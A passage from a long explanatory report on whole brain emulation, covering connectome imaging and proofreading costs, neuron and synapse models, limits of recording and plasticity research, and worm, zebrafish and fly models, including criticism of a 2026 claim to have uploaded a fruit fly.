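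Software first aligns neighbouring images, then decides which voxels belong to the same cell. The best alignment software misaligns as few as 0.06 percent of image pairs. At that rate, an axon one millimetre long, which crosses 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart, could meet 30 misalignments. Some axons in a human brain are more than a hundred times longer. A single wrong join can attach everything beyond it to the wrong neuron.

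People have to find these errors, which has been the most expensive part of the process. In a mouse, correcting one pyramidal cell's nearby axon branches takes about 40 hours. Pyramidal cells are common cortical neurons that are especially hard to trace. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at $400 per neuron, with proofreaders paid $10 an hour.

Google's PATHFINDER automates much of the checking. It generates many ways of joining the fragments into whole neurons, and a neural network scores how closely each result resembles a real neuron. The network learned what real neurons look like, including how they branch and curve, from thousands of human-verified reconstructions. On one set of high-quality electron microscope images, PATHFINDER let proofreaders cover 84 times as much tissue. The gain could be smaller for other kinds of images and for human brains. Because the network gives normal-looking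 neurons higher scores, it could also "correct" a real oddity in someone's wiring, which would matter more for an upload than for a map of a typical mouse brain.

PRISM, a method from the non-profit research organization E11 Bio, makes neurons easier to tell apart. It uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 harmless marker proteins, and each neuron makes a random combination of them that works as a barcode. Researchers then swell the tissue fivefold, stain for the proteins in several rounds, and match fragments with the same barcode. They can do this even across gaps of hundreds of micrometres, which makes losing a slice much less harmful. In a test on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, automatic tracing was eight times more accurate with barcodes than with a single colour.

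Eighteen proteins that are each present or absent give 2^18, or about 262,000, possible barcodes. In a human brain, roughly 330,000 neurons would share each one. Software could usually tell these neurons apart by position, and with more proteins, fewer neurons would share a barcode. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 proteins, about 10 million neurons, or roughly one in 8,000, would share a barcode with a cell they connect to.

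Getting barcodes into a person is the harder problem. Only living neurons can make the proteins, so a gene therapy would have to reach nearly every neuron before the person died. One of the better viruses that doctors could inject into the bloodstream reaches 5 to 20 percent of brain cells. Barcodes also can't help anyone whose brain is already fixed. PATHFINDER has neither limitation, so better tracing software seems more useful for human uploading. Barcodes could still make mouse connectomes much cheaper.

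### The largest pieces of mammalian brain

The largest mammalian samples so far are the cubic millimetre of human brain and a piece of mouse visual cortex of the same size. The mouse sample holds about 120,000 neurons, and software has detected 523 million synapses in it. The images take up more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes). By January 2025, people had corrected the reconstructed axons of about 1,700 of those neurons. The human sample, which is less than a millionth of a human brain, comes from the temporal cortex and contains about 16,000 neurons. People had fully corrected the reconstructions of 104 of them.

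The next step up is about 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or 2 to 3 percent of the whole. The Allen Institute leads one such project, and a Harvard-led group is working on another in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. The Harvard project seems to have been affected by changes to US research funding in early 2025, although its technical work has apparently continued. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the images used to make a complete fly connectome, now wants to use electron microscopy instead for smaller projects that compare samples, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

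### How long a human brain would take

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. If each voxel is 10 nanometres wide, one millimetre is 100,000 voxels long, so a cubic millimetre contains 10^15 voxels and the whole brain contains about 1.2 × 10^21.

A 91-beam electron microscope averaging 200 million voxels per second would image 6.3 × 10^15 voxels in a year, or 6.3 cubic millimetres. LICONN took 6.5 hours to image about 0.001 cubic millimetres, or about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year at that rate. LICONN's voxels are larger, so the gap in volume is smaller than the gap in voxel rates. The third row below is a hypothetical case in which tissue prepared as in LICONN is imaged with ExA-SPIM, a fast light microscope that images 946 million voxels per second, about 56 times LICONN's rate.

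| Method | Cubic millimetres per microscope per year | Microscope-years for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy with 91 beams | 6.3 | 190,000 |
| LICONN as demonstrated | 1.3 | 900,000 |
| LICONN tissue at ExA-SPIM's speed | 75 | 16,000 |

The electron microscope figure is probably too low. The same calculation gives 80 microscope-years for a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres, which matches the projection in Zanichelli and colleagues of twenty machines running for four years. Nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain at this resolution. In discussing the Allen Institute's project, Zanichelli and colleagues also give a higher estimate of 40 to 50 machines for five years, or 200 to 250 microscope-years. Scaling this up by volume gives about half a million microscope-years for a human brain.

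The figure of 16,000 is for a microscope that doesn't exist, one with both ExA-SPIM's speed and LICONN's detail. ExA-SPIM can image a whole mouse brain in a day, but in tissue expanded fourfold it resolves only 250 nanometres sideways and 750 in depth. Matching LICONN's detail with the same optics would require expanding the tissue 50- to 60-fold. A new lens should improve the sideways resolution to between 50 and 150 nanometres, which is still slightly too coarse for dense tracing. Nothing in physics seems to prevent such a microscope, and building one would do more for human scanning than buying thousands of today's machines.

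### What it would cost

Cost estimates for mapping a mouse brain have fallen quickly. Schons summarizes a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, which estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and human proofreading $7 billion to $21 billion. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years and produce 500 petabytes of data, and the whole project could take 17 years. A mouse brain has 70 million neurons, so proofreading would cost $100 to $300 per neuron.

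Schons now thinks a mouse connectome could take about five years and cost $100 million, although later in the same essay he puts the cost of the first one in the low hundreds of millions. Nearly all of the drop from earlier estimates comes from proofreading. He gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. If he means hours of a proofreader's time, proofreading a whole mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours and cost $74 million at $10 an hour. The new estimates are plausible if PATHFINDER works as well across the whole brain as it did on its test images.

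At the same rate, a human brain would need about 18 billion hours of proofreading, which would take nine million people a year and cost roughly $180 billion. An 84-fold improvement is enough to make proofreading a mouse brain affordable, but a human brain would require software that almost never needs human help.

Imaging costs depend heavily on the method. If an electron microscope lasts four years, 190,000 microscope-years would take 47,500 machines. At $5 million each, plus the same amount for maintenance, they would cost about $475 billion. ExA-SPIM microscopes cost $175,000 to $250,000 each, so 16,000 of them could image a brain in a year for $3 billion to $4 billion, not counting chemicals, staff and buildings. Schons expects the first human connectome to cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions, because laboratories could reuse the microscopes. He multiplied his mouse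 estimates by a thousand and assumes that software will do nearly all the proofreading.

Storing the images would be expensive but manageable. At two bytes per voxel, the raw images would fill 2.4 zettabytes, and Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 zettabytes for all the world's digital storage in 2025. One compression method shrinks electron microscope images by up to 128 times without harming the tracing, which would leave about 19 exabytes. Storing that at a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month would cost $4.5 billion a year. Colour images would need more space, since each extra dye adds a full set of images. A project could save money by deleting images once it had traced them, but then nobody could check them for details that later turned out to matter.

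### Why the brain can't be alive

Scanning a living brain in the same detail would leave the person alive and allow another attempt if the first failed. However, every known method of doing this from outside the brain runs into physical limits.

Electrons can pass through only a very thin slice of tissue. Light scatters in tissue, so even advanced microscopes reach only about a millimetre into a mouse's brain. X-rays pass through a whole head, but finer detail requires a much larger dose, and a resolution of 10 nanometres would require far more than a lethal dose.

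Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is harmless, but its signal comes from hydrogen atoms, and a tiny voxel contains very few of them. Shrinking voxels from a tenth of a millimetre wide to 10 nanometres reduces the tissue in each one, and so the signal, by a factor of a trillion. The signal-to-noise ratio improves only with the square root of the number of measurements, so making up the difference would take 10^24 times as many. A living brain also moves by far more than the width of a synapse with every heartbeat.

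These limits apply to scanning from outside. Transmitting the data is less of an obstacle than getting a sensor close enough to every synapse. Sending out a petabyte, roughly enough to describe the wiring and synaptic strengths, would take a year at about 250 megabits per second, which many home internet connections can manage. A swarm of tiny devices inside the brain might get close enough in principle, but nobody has built anything close to a swarm that could move through 1.2 litres of densely packed tissue, measure 100 trillion synapses and report where each one was, all without disturbing the person's thoughts.

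## Turning a wiring map into a working brain

A connectome cannot run as a program by itself. A simulation also requires data on how much input makes each neuron fire, whether each synapse excites or inhibits the next cell, how strong and how fast its effect is, and how all of this changes with experience. The wiring alone provides little of this data. Biologists published the first wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but nobody has yet built a faithful emulation of the worm.

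It can be unclear even whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a worm neuron that has the molecular machinery to inhibit its partner but excites it, because it also releases a neuropeptide, a small protein-like signalling molecule. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, therefore separates two tasks that an upload requires: scanning a particular brain and "functionalization", which means working out the rules by which neurons compute and change.

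### A neuron as an equation

One of the simplest models of a spiking neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire model. It treats the cell as a single point that adds up incoming current, gradually leaks charge, and fires when its voltage gets high enough:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R I

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, and dV/dt is how fast it changes. V_rest is the voltage the cell returns to when nothing disturbs it. I is the current entering through the synapses and R is the membrane's resistance, so R times I is how far the current would eventually push the voltage. The time constant τ sets how quickly the voltage responds. When V reaches a threshold, the model registers a spike and resets V.

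Suppose a neuron rests at −70 millivolts, fires at −50 and resets to −70. Its time constant is 20 milliseconds and its resistance is 100 megaohms. A steady current of 0.15 nanoamps raises the voltage by 15 millivolts, to −55, so the neuron never fires. A current of 0.3 nanoamps pushes the voltage towards −40, and it reaches −50 after 20 × ln(30/10), or about 22 milliseconds. The neuron then fires and resets, repeating this about 45 times a second.

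In this model, a spike is just a rule that the programmer added. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley showed in 1952 how a real spike arises, using experiments on the giant axon of the squid. Their equation follows the flow of charged atoms through channels in the membrane:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The three subtracted terms are the currents through sodium channels, through potassium channels and through a constant leak. Each g is how easily charge would flow if all channels of that kind were open, and each E is the voltage at which the flow would stop. The quantities m, h and n describe how far the channels' gates are open, and each varies between 0 and 1 according to its own equation, which depends on the voltage. A small rise in voltage opens sodium channels, which raises the voltage further, until the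 sodium channels shut and potassium channels bring the voltage back down.

Multi-compartment models also include the neuron's shape. They divide the cell into connected segments, each with its own voltage and channels, so that a branch can react strongly to several inputs that reach it together, or produce its own local spike. Some models use thousands of segments, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five may be enough in many situations. Each added segment or channel type adds more numbers that researchers have to measure or guess.

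Synapses need equations too. The crudest models make the receiving cell's current jump by a fixed amount each time the sending cell spikes. Better ones let the effect rise and fade over time and include receptors whose response depends on the receiving cell's voltage.

### Why fitting a model can give the wrong answer

Schons thinks the main obstacle to emulating even small brains is getting the data to set these numbers, or parameters, correctly. A digital neuron with a few synapses has at least hundreds of parameters, and a detailed one often has millions.

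Researchers fit a neuron model by searching for parameters that make its output match recordings from a real neuron. They used to adjust the parameters by hand. Later they turned to genetic algorithms, which try many sets of parameters, keep those that best match features such as firing rate and spike shape, and vary them to produce the next batch. Some newer simulators calculate how each parameter contributes to the error and adjust all the parameters together, much as engineers train AI models.

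A good fit does not guarantee the right parameters, though. Suppose neuron B has the same resting voltage and threshold as the neuron in the example above, neuron A, but a time constant of 43 milliseconds and a resistance of 167 megaohms. At 0.3 nanoamps, both fire every 22 milliseconds, so a researcher who recorded only their spikes at that current could not tell them apart. At half the current, A stops firing, while B still fires about 14 times a second.

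Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) showed the extent of this problem in a small circuit. They modelled the neurons that produce a repeating three-part rhythm in the lobster's stomach, using three cells and seven synapses. They gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, used five or six versions of each cell, and simulated all 20,250,000 combinations. About 4 million produced bursts of firing in the right order, and 452,516 also matched recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures of timing.

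The successful circuits included every possible combination of cell versions, and six of the seven synapses ranged from absent to the strongest value tested. Even among circuits whose rhythms differed by less than 10 percent on all 15 measures, most synapses covered that full range.

In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of models can establish how real circuits are built. That is a fair objection to conclusions about lobsters, although Prinz and colleagues also cite measurements showing that the same identified neuron had several times more of a given channel in one animal than in another. The objection matters less for uploading because, if many sets of parameters produce the same rhythm, recording the rhythm cannot show which set a particular animal has, however much real animals vary.

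The lobster result is partly encouraging because it suggests that a copy may not need the exact value for every synapse. But the values have to suit one another, and almost 98 percent of the combinations failed to match the recordings. A set that works in ordinary conditions may also fail in unusual ones. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* describes how real versions of this circuit produce much the same rhythm in normal conditions but break down in different ways at extreme temperatures. An upload with the wrong parameters might likewise resemble the person in everyday situations but react differently in an emergency.

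Disturbing a circuit on purpose helps narrow down the possibilities, just as halving the current separates A from B. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* describes injecting current into a rhythmic circuit, where the resulting shifts in timing reveal how strongly the cells connect. Better statistics also help. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* describes a neural network that finds the whole range of parameters compatible with the data, which at least shows researchers what they don't yet know. The paper applies this method to a 31-parameter model of the equivalent circuit in a crab.

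*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* found that model rhythmic circuits tolerate errors in their synapses better than errors in the cells' own ion channels. This is awkward for uploading because scans show synapses much more clearly than ion channels.

### Signals that bypass the wiring

Randi and colleagues tested how well the worm's wiring predicts the signals between its neurons. They engineered worms so that a pulse of light could activate one neuron at a time while the others glowed as they became active. Using 113 worms, they measured responses in 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66 percent of the possible pairs in the head. They then used a model based on the connectome to predict the same responses.

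The model predicted some of the strong responses, but across all pairs its predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time. When the team fitted the strength and sign of each known connection, the predictions improved, but the match was still poor.

Part of the explanation is that neurons also release signalling molecules that drift to cells they do not touch. The team repeated the experiment in mutant worms that lack a protein involved in much of this release. In these worms, a smaller share of neuron pairs responded to each other, and the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better. Some of the drifting signals took effect in less than a second, so a model cannot treat them all as slow background changes.

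Wiring still had some predictive value in the experiment, since neurons with a direct connection were more likely to respond to each other than neurons without one. The team held the worms still and relied on common assumptions about how fast worm neurons react, so the mismatch may be partly due to the model. The worm is also an unusual case, because most of its neurons are thought not to produce spikes.

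But human brains also use neuropeptides. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* describes this "wireless" signalling as essential in all nervous systems. The paper presents a draft map of it for the worm, made by combining the positions of the cells, the genes active in each, and tests of which peptides act on which receptors. A scan that identified peptides and receptors in a human brain might therefore recover some of these connections, but one that showed only the shapes of cells would miss them.

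### How much activity anyone can record

Recording a living brain's activity would supply much of the information missing from a wiring map. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as of September 2025 nobody had recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to distinguish individual cells and individual spikes.

Calcium imaging covers the most neurons. Researchers give the neurons a protein that glows when calcium rises inside an active cell, but the glow is too slow to show every spike. Voltage imaging uses proteins that respond directly to voltage and can be fast enough, but so far it covers fewer cells. Electrodes time spikes to the millisecond but record from a few thousand neurons at most.

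| Animal | Neurons | Best coverage of single cells at once | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About 50% | 1.7 |
| Larval zebrafish, calcium imaging | 100,000 | About 80% | 1 |
| Larval zebrafish, voltage imaging | 100,000 | 25–33%, in one fish | Over 200 |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Upper third of the brain, with deeper cells hard to distinguish | 8–12 |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 million neurons (1.4%) | 2 |

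Researchers can record single neurons in people only during medical treatment, and only in very small regions. Small animals can be difficult to record too. A crawling worm bends and twists so much that software loses track of its neurons, and air-filled tubes in a fly's brain scatter light.

The mouse recording yields about 2 million measurements per second. Schons calculates that sampling every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would yield 17.2 trillion, or 8.6 million times as many. The more serious problem is that light cannot reach most of a large brain and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recordings of mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. An uploading project would probably have to infer most of a person's neural activity from the preserved brain.

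### Predicting function from structure

Zanichelli and colleagues propose using worms, young fish and fruit flies to learn how to predict neurons' electrical behaviour from their visible features. Researchers would record activity across an animal's brain, stimulate individual neurons to see which others respond, and then map the same brain. With data from enough animals, they could train a model to make these predictions, then apply it to brains that are too big to record.

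There is good evidence that one important property, the strength of a synapse, can be inferred from its structure. In a 2021 experiment on slices of mouse cortex, researchers measured the strength of connections electrically and then examined them with an electron microscope. The size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength. Nobody has shown that structure reveals everything an upload would need, such as how readily each neuron fires or how fast each synapse recovers. Schons calls the general approach "speculative" and "surprisingly underexplored", and thinks that studies costing tens of millions of dollars could show what data a mammal's brain would require.

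The lobster circuits suggest that a model built from average values could fail. If a person has unusually few channels of one kind and a second kind makes up for it, using the average for both would upset the balance, possibly even in a circuit where each average is a reasonable guess by itself. A scan for uploading would therefore do better to measure the important channels directly in the person's own brain than to use typical values.

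A different approach is to train an artificial neural network to predict recorded brain activity without modelling the underlying biology. Neuroscientists often call the result a digital twin. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, a network trained on recordings from the visual cortex of several mice watching videos. The network could predict how neurons would respond to new videos, and it adapted to a new mouse with relatively little extra data. It also predicted responses to moving dots and noise patterns, although it was trained on natural videos.

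The team also used what the model had learned about each neuron's responses to predict its cell type, features of its branches, and which neurons it connected to, in a mouse whose visual cortex researchers had both recorded and mapped. This is good evidence that structure and function are closely related in the cortex, which Zanichelli and colleagues' proposal depends on. However, uploading from a preserved brain would require the reverse, predicting activity from anatomy.

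In the terms used earlier, this kind of digital twin is a simulation, because its units do not correspond to the mouse's neurons. It covers part of one sense and predicts calcium signals rather than individual spikes. It could still help to build an emulation, because researchers could test thousands of images on it and show a real mouse only the most informative ones.

### How synapses change

A model that reproduced all of a person's present brain activity would still lack plasticity. Synapses change on several time scales, and the slower changes are less well understood.

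A synapse grows weaker or stronger with use over hundreds of milliseconds to seconds. In one standard model, the synapse has a limited supply of transmitter, and each spike uses up part of it. If each spike uses half of what is left, a second spike that arrives before the supply recovers has half the effect of the first, and a third has a quarter.

Over minutes to hours, synapses change in ways that can last. Under a common rule, a synapse strengthens if the sending cell fires up to a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving cell, and weakens if the order is reversed. This rule is too simple, because real synapses also respond to how often cells fire and whether they fire in bursts. More detailed models track the calcium that enters the receiving cell. Over days to weeks, neurons grow new synapses and remove old ones, which changes the connectome itself.

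Without these lasting changes, a model cannot form new memories. In neuron A, any voltage disturbance shrinks to less than 1 percent of its original size within 100 milliseconds. Groups of neurons can keep a signal going for longer by exciting one another, but once that activity stops, a network with fixed synapses retains no trace of it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. The upload could remember its childhood, because the scan captured the synapses that store those memories, but it would forget a visitor soon after they left.

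### What it would cost to learn the rules

Working out the rules of plasticity is difficult because the methods that show synapses in full detail destroy the tissue. A researcher can preserve a brain an hour after an animal learns something, or a week after, but cannot do both to the same brain. Neurons in a dish are easier to measure repeatedly, but they may not behave as they would in a brain. Existing models match how synapses respond to particular patterns of stimulation in the laboratory, but nobody knows whether the models also hold for brain activity in ordinary life.

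The memo describes the data researchers would need, with each entry recording how a neuron of a given type and state changes after receiving given inputs for a given time. To produce an entry, a laboratory would grow a neuron from stem cells for one to three months, stimulate it, preserve it with chemicals at a chosen moment and measure its molecules. Each entry would cost roughly $30 to $100. Because the chemicals kill the cell, tracking a change at ten points in time would take ten similar neurons.

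The total cost depends almost entirely on how many measurements are necessary, which nobody knows.

| Measurements | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| 1 million | $100 million |
| 10 million | $0.5–1 billion |
| 100 million | $5–10 billion |
| 10 billion | $500 billion–1 trillion |

Testing 1,000 types of neuron, each in ten starting states, with ten patterns of input and at ten points in time, would take a million measurements, without repeating any. If the rules also depend on two neuromodulators, and researchers test every pairing of ten concentrations of each, the number rises to 100 million. Real brains use far more than two neuromodulators, so the project is feasible only if simpler rules can predict the results for most combinations.

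The alternative is to simulate the molecules in a synapse on a computer and derive the rules from the simulation. This would currently cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement as the laboratory work. But a simulation shows every step of the change rather than one moment, and better algorithms could make it much cheaper. The memo expresses strong doubt about a third idea, inferring the rules from brain scans of living people, because each measurement averages over thousands to millions of neurons and many different rules could produce the same average.

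These figures are rough calculations that the author made with the help of an AI model, and no laboratory has tried anything on this scale. They are most useful for showing what the cost depends on. Most of the money would probably need to be spent only once, since the basic rules should be largely the same in everyone. But genetic differences affect learning, so some measurements might have to be repeated with neurons grown from the cells of the person being uploaded.

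### What slightly wrong rules could do to a person

People can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, but small chemical changes can alter how they feel and what they remember. Some antidepressants change how people process emotions. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form memories, and so does lack of sleep. The memo concludes that an upload with slightly wrong rules would probably still be coherent and recognizable, but might learn differently, have trouble controlling its emotions and develop a different personality, much like someone who had taken a drug for years. It might also enter states that no biological brain can reach, with effects that nobody could predict from medicine.

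The comparison with drugs is only suggestive, because benzodiazepines also make neurons less active straight away. Their effects therefore do not show how much a change in the rules of plasticity matters by itself. But errors in those rules can accumulate. If a model made a group of synapses an extra 0.1 percent stronger each day, and nothing corrected the error, they would be 0.7 percent too strong after a week and 44 percent too strong after a year. The upload could pass a week of tests and still become a noticeably different person within the year. Real brains have processes that keep synapses from growing without limit, and an upload would need accurate versions of those as well.

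## What worm, fly and fish models have shown

Models built on the real wiring of small animals have correctly predicted which neurons take part in some simple behaviours. No model yet reproduces all of its animal's behaviour, or what a particular animal had learned.

### The worm, forty years after its wiring diagram

The worm *C. elegans* is a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. A team spent 15 years making the 1986 diagram of its wiring. Their computer's 64 kilobytes of memory were not enough for the work, so they traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed microscope images. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles, and 600 gap junctions. As Zanichelli and colleagues explain, the diagram combined images of five worms, including a larva and a male, so it did not describe any single animal. Later maps of individual worms showed that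 as many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

Several teams have tried to build a working simulation of the worm from its wiring. OpenWorm, an open-science project that began in 2011, made a virtual body and neuron models at several levels of detail. Its virtual worm can crawl, but researchers had directly measured only a few of the real worm's ion channels, so the project borrowed values from other species. In the version it described in 2018, signals ran only from the neurons to the body, so the neurons received no feedback about the body's movements.

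A Chinese model called BAAIWorm closed that loop in 2024. It simulates 136 neurons in detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and a soft body with 96 muscles moving in fluid. The simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical, much as a real one does. The team checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings and grouped the rest with whichever of the five they resembled in function. They then searched for synapse settings that reproduced recorded brain activity. As the lobster circuits in the previous section show, such a search can find settings that work but are not the animal's own. Zigzagging is also a small part of what a worm does. Living worms sleep, change how they search when food runs out, and learn to avoid smells that they associate with harm.

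Another approach is to train models on recordings of neural activity alone, without using the wiring. Artificial neural networks trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. If the error kept shrinking with more data as it had so far, predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

An ordinary home computer can run the worm models, but researchers still lack the electrical properties of most of the worm's neurons, a recording of its whole nervous system, and reliable maps of its gap junctions. Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that included neuropeptides, although these carry many of the worm's signals. The existing data are scattered across laboratories, none of which has all the necessary skills. In 2023 researchers proposed systematically stimulating the neurons to learn how each one responds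 to its inputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. The history of worm simulation is strong evidence that a wiring diagram and a fast computer are not enough. Because nobody has yet paid for an attempt on the scale proposed in 2023, it is weaker evidence that the problem is intractable.

### The zebrafish, with activity and wiring from one brain

A larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons, and its body is transparent, so researchers can watch activity in most of its brain through a microscope. Unlike most worm neurons, zebrafish neurons fire spikes.

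ZAPBench, a public benchmark from 2025, tests how well models predict that activity. It contains two hours of recordings from more than 70,000 neurons in one fish. Researchers held the fish's head still in gel and showed it moving stripes, flashes and other scenes. Electrodes picked up signals from its motor nerves, so the scenes moved when it tried to swim. Modellers train their models on part of the recording and test them on the rest, including activity during one type of scene that was left out of training.

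The best-known attempt used a network that worked directly on the raw video of the brain. In the unfamiliar scene, it predicted the next moment better than later ones. Training it first on two other fish did not help. That result comes from a single early attempt, but if it holds up, it will be harder to fill gaps in one brain with data from others. The recording captures only about one image per second, while the fastest neurons in a larval zebrafish fire roughly a hundred times per second.

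Knowing the wiring should improve such models, and data to test this are becoming available. Januszewski and Jain (2026) report in *A connectomics milestone* that their team at Google has released a preliminary dataset with activity and wiring from the same fish. As of September 2026, a fully proofread map of the zebrafish brain was still to come.

In 2024 a team mapped about 3,000 neurons in the part of one zebrafish's brainstem that holds the eyes steady. Their very simple model, with connection strengths based on synapse counts, correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position. The team checked this against recordings from 20 other fish. The result is impressive for wiring alone, but it is a prediction about zebrafish in general, not about the fish whose brain the team mapped.

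### Three maps of the fly

The fruit fly has the largest brain that anyone has mapped completely. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of a female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. The map did not include the ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, which controls the legs and wings.

Two maps published in 2026 include the cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, published in *Nature* in June, covers about 160,000 neurons in another female. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, published by Berg, Beckett and colleagues in September, describes a male nervous system with 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Correcting the software's errors in the female map took 155 people a total of 38.6 years of work, or about half an hour per neuron. The male map took 44 years of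 labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

The map of the female fly's brain and nerve cord is not fully complete, because the team has identified the cells on both sides of only 18 percent of the synapses that its software detected. The relative strengths of connections between cell types still agree well with those in earlier maps, so the gaps may matter little for studying flies in general, but they would matter more for copying a single fly.

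The same map suggests that much of a fly's behaviour starts outside the brain regions that learn and navigate. The neurons that move a body part get their strongest input from sensors in that same part, and long-range connections coordinate these local loops. "Cognitive regions of the brain are not probably the immediate cause of most actions," said Rachel Wilson, a neurobiologist who helped create the map, in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. Wilson's team estimated these influences from the wiring and has not yet tested them in living flies. If they are right, a model of the brain without the nerve cord leaves out most of what makes a fly move.

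### What the 2024 brain model got right

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the FlyWire map into a model of the whole fly brain. Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, as described earlier. When a neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of the neurons it connects to, and the effect is larger where it has more synapses. Whether the voltage rises or falls depends on the firing neuron's transmitter, which software had predicted from microscope images.

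The researchers could then activate a few sensory neurons in the model and see which others fired. The main result, quoted in Fanatical Futurist (2026), was that activating the neurons that taste sugar or water correctly predicted which neurons respond to tastes and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. The model also identified pathways involved in grooming. Nobody had fitted the model to recordings of these behaviours, so these results are good evidence that wiring carries a lot of information about function.

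The fly model had no body, and it left out the shapes of the cells, the detailed timing of transmitters, and most of what changes a fly's responses from hour to hour, such as hunger, hormones and learning. It still comes close to the minimal standard for a brain emulation, though it is doubtful that it meets every requirement, especially the one for diverse cell types.

### "We've uploaded a fruit fly"

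In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, posted a video on X. It showed a virtual fly that searched a sandpit for banana and occasionally groomed itself. Beside it, a brain made of dots flickered above the words "simultaneous brain emulation". A couple of days later the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The posts drew millions of views.

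The announcement, which Human Progress reposted as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, attributed the fly's behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". It also said Shiu's model predicted motor behaviour with 95 percent accuracy, a figure that is hard to interpret because the model has no muscles or limbs.

Eon had joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body from a Swiss laboratory. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, the most careful of the critical accounts, describes a loop with four steps:

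1. Something happens to the virtual body. A leg touches sugar, for example, or dust settles on the antennae, and this activates matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and activity spreads through its neurons.
3. Software reads a small set of descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the cord. Eon picked them by hand. The software translates their activity into commands such as "walk forward", "turn left", "groom" or "feed".
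4. Controllers in the body model carry out the command. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

The brain model therefore selected among a few behaviours but did not generate the movements. One type of descending neuron set the walking speed and two others steered, while NeuroMechFly's existing walking controllers moved the six legs. Eon did not simulate the thousands of nerve cord neurons that control the legs in a real fly.

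Eon was open about much of this in a technical post on 10 March, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), where it called the fly "very much a work-in-progress". It compared the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let you predict where the car will go without simulating its engine. Eon also described the visual activity in the video as "somewhat decorative" and said the demonstration did not prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour. Far fewer people probably read the post than saw the claim on X.

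Critics argued that the video could not show whether the brain model was any good. Preserving Hope points out that three rules would have produced much the same video: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, adds that the body's controllers would turn even a noisy, badly timed signal into a neat step. It also notes that the video drew on two separate brain models. Shiu's model steered the body, while the flickering dots came from a model of the fly's visual system, which its makers had built from a general template of the circuit and trained on a task. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network attached to the body in this way might produce a walking fly, and that Eon had not published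 enough detail for anyone to rule this out.

Andregg responded in an interview with The Verge that uploading is not "a binary concept" and comes in different levels. Preserving Hope replies that Shiu's model would then have been a partial upload before Eon worked on it, as would any model that uses real wiring. Shiu, by then Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

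Andregg is right that fidelity comes in degrees, but an upload has to be a copy of one individual, and nobody has shown that Eon's fly kept anything the scanned fly had learned. Even calling it a "digital twin" may be an overstatement. In *The embodied brain*, Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026) call a model with a body a digital twin only if it represents one particular animal and researchers keep updating it with measurements from that animal.

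### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington posted a deliberately absurd model. *The digital sphinx* (2026) connects the worm's wiring to a fly's body.

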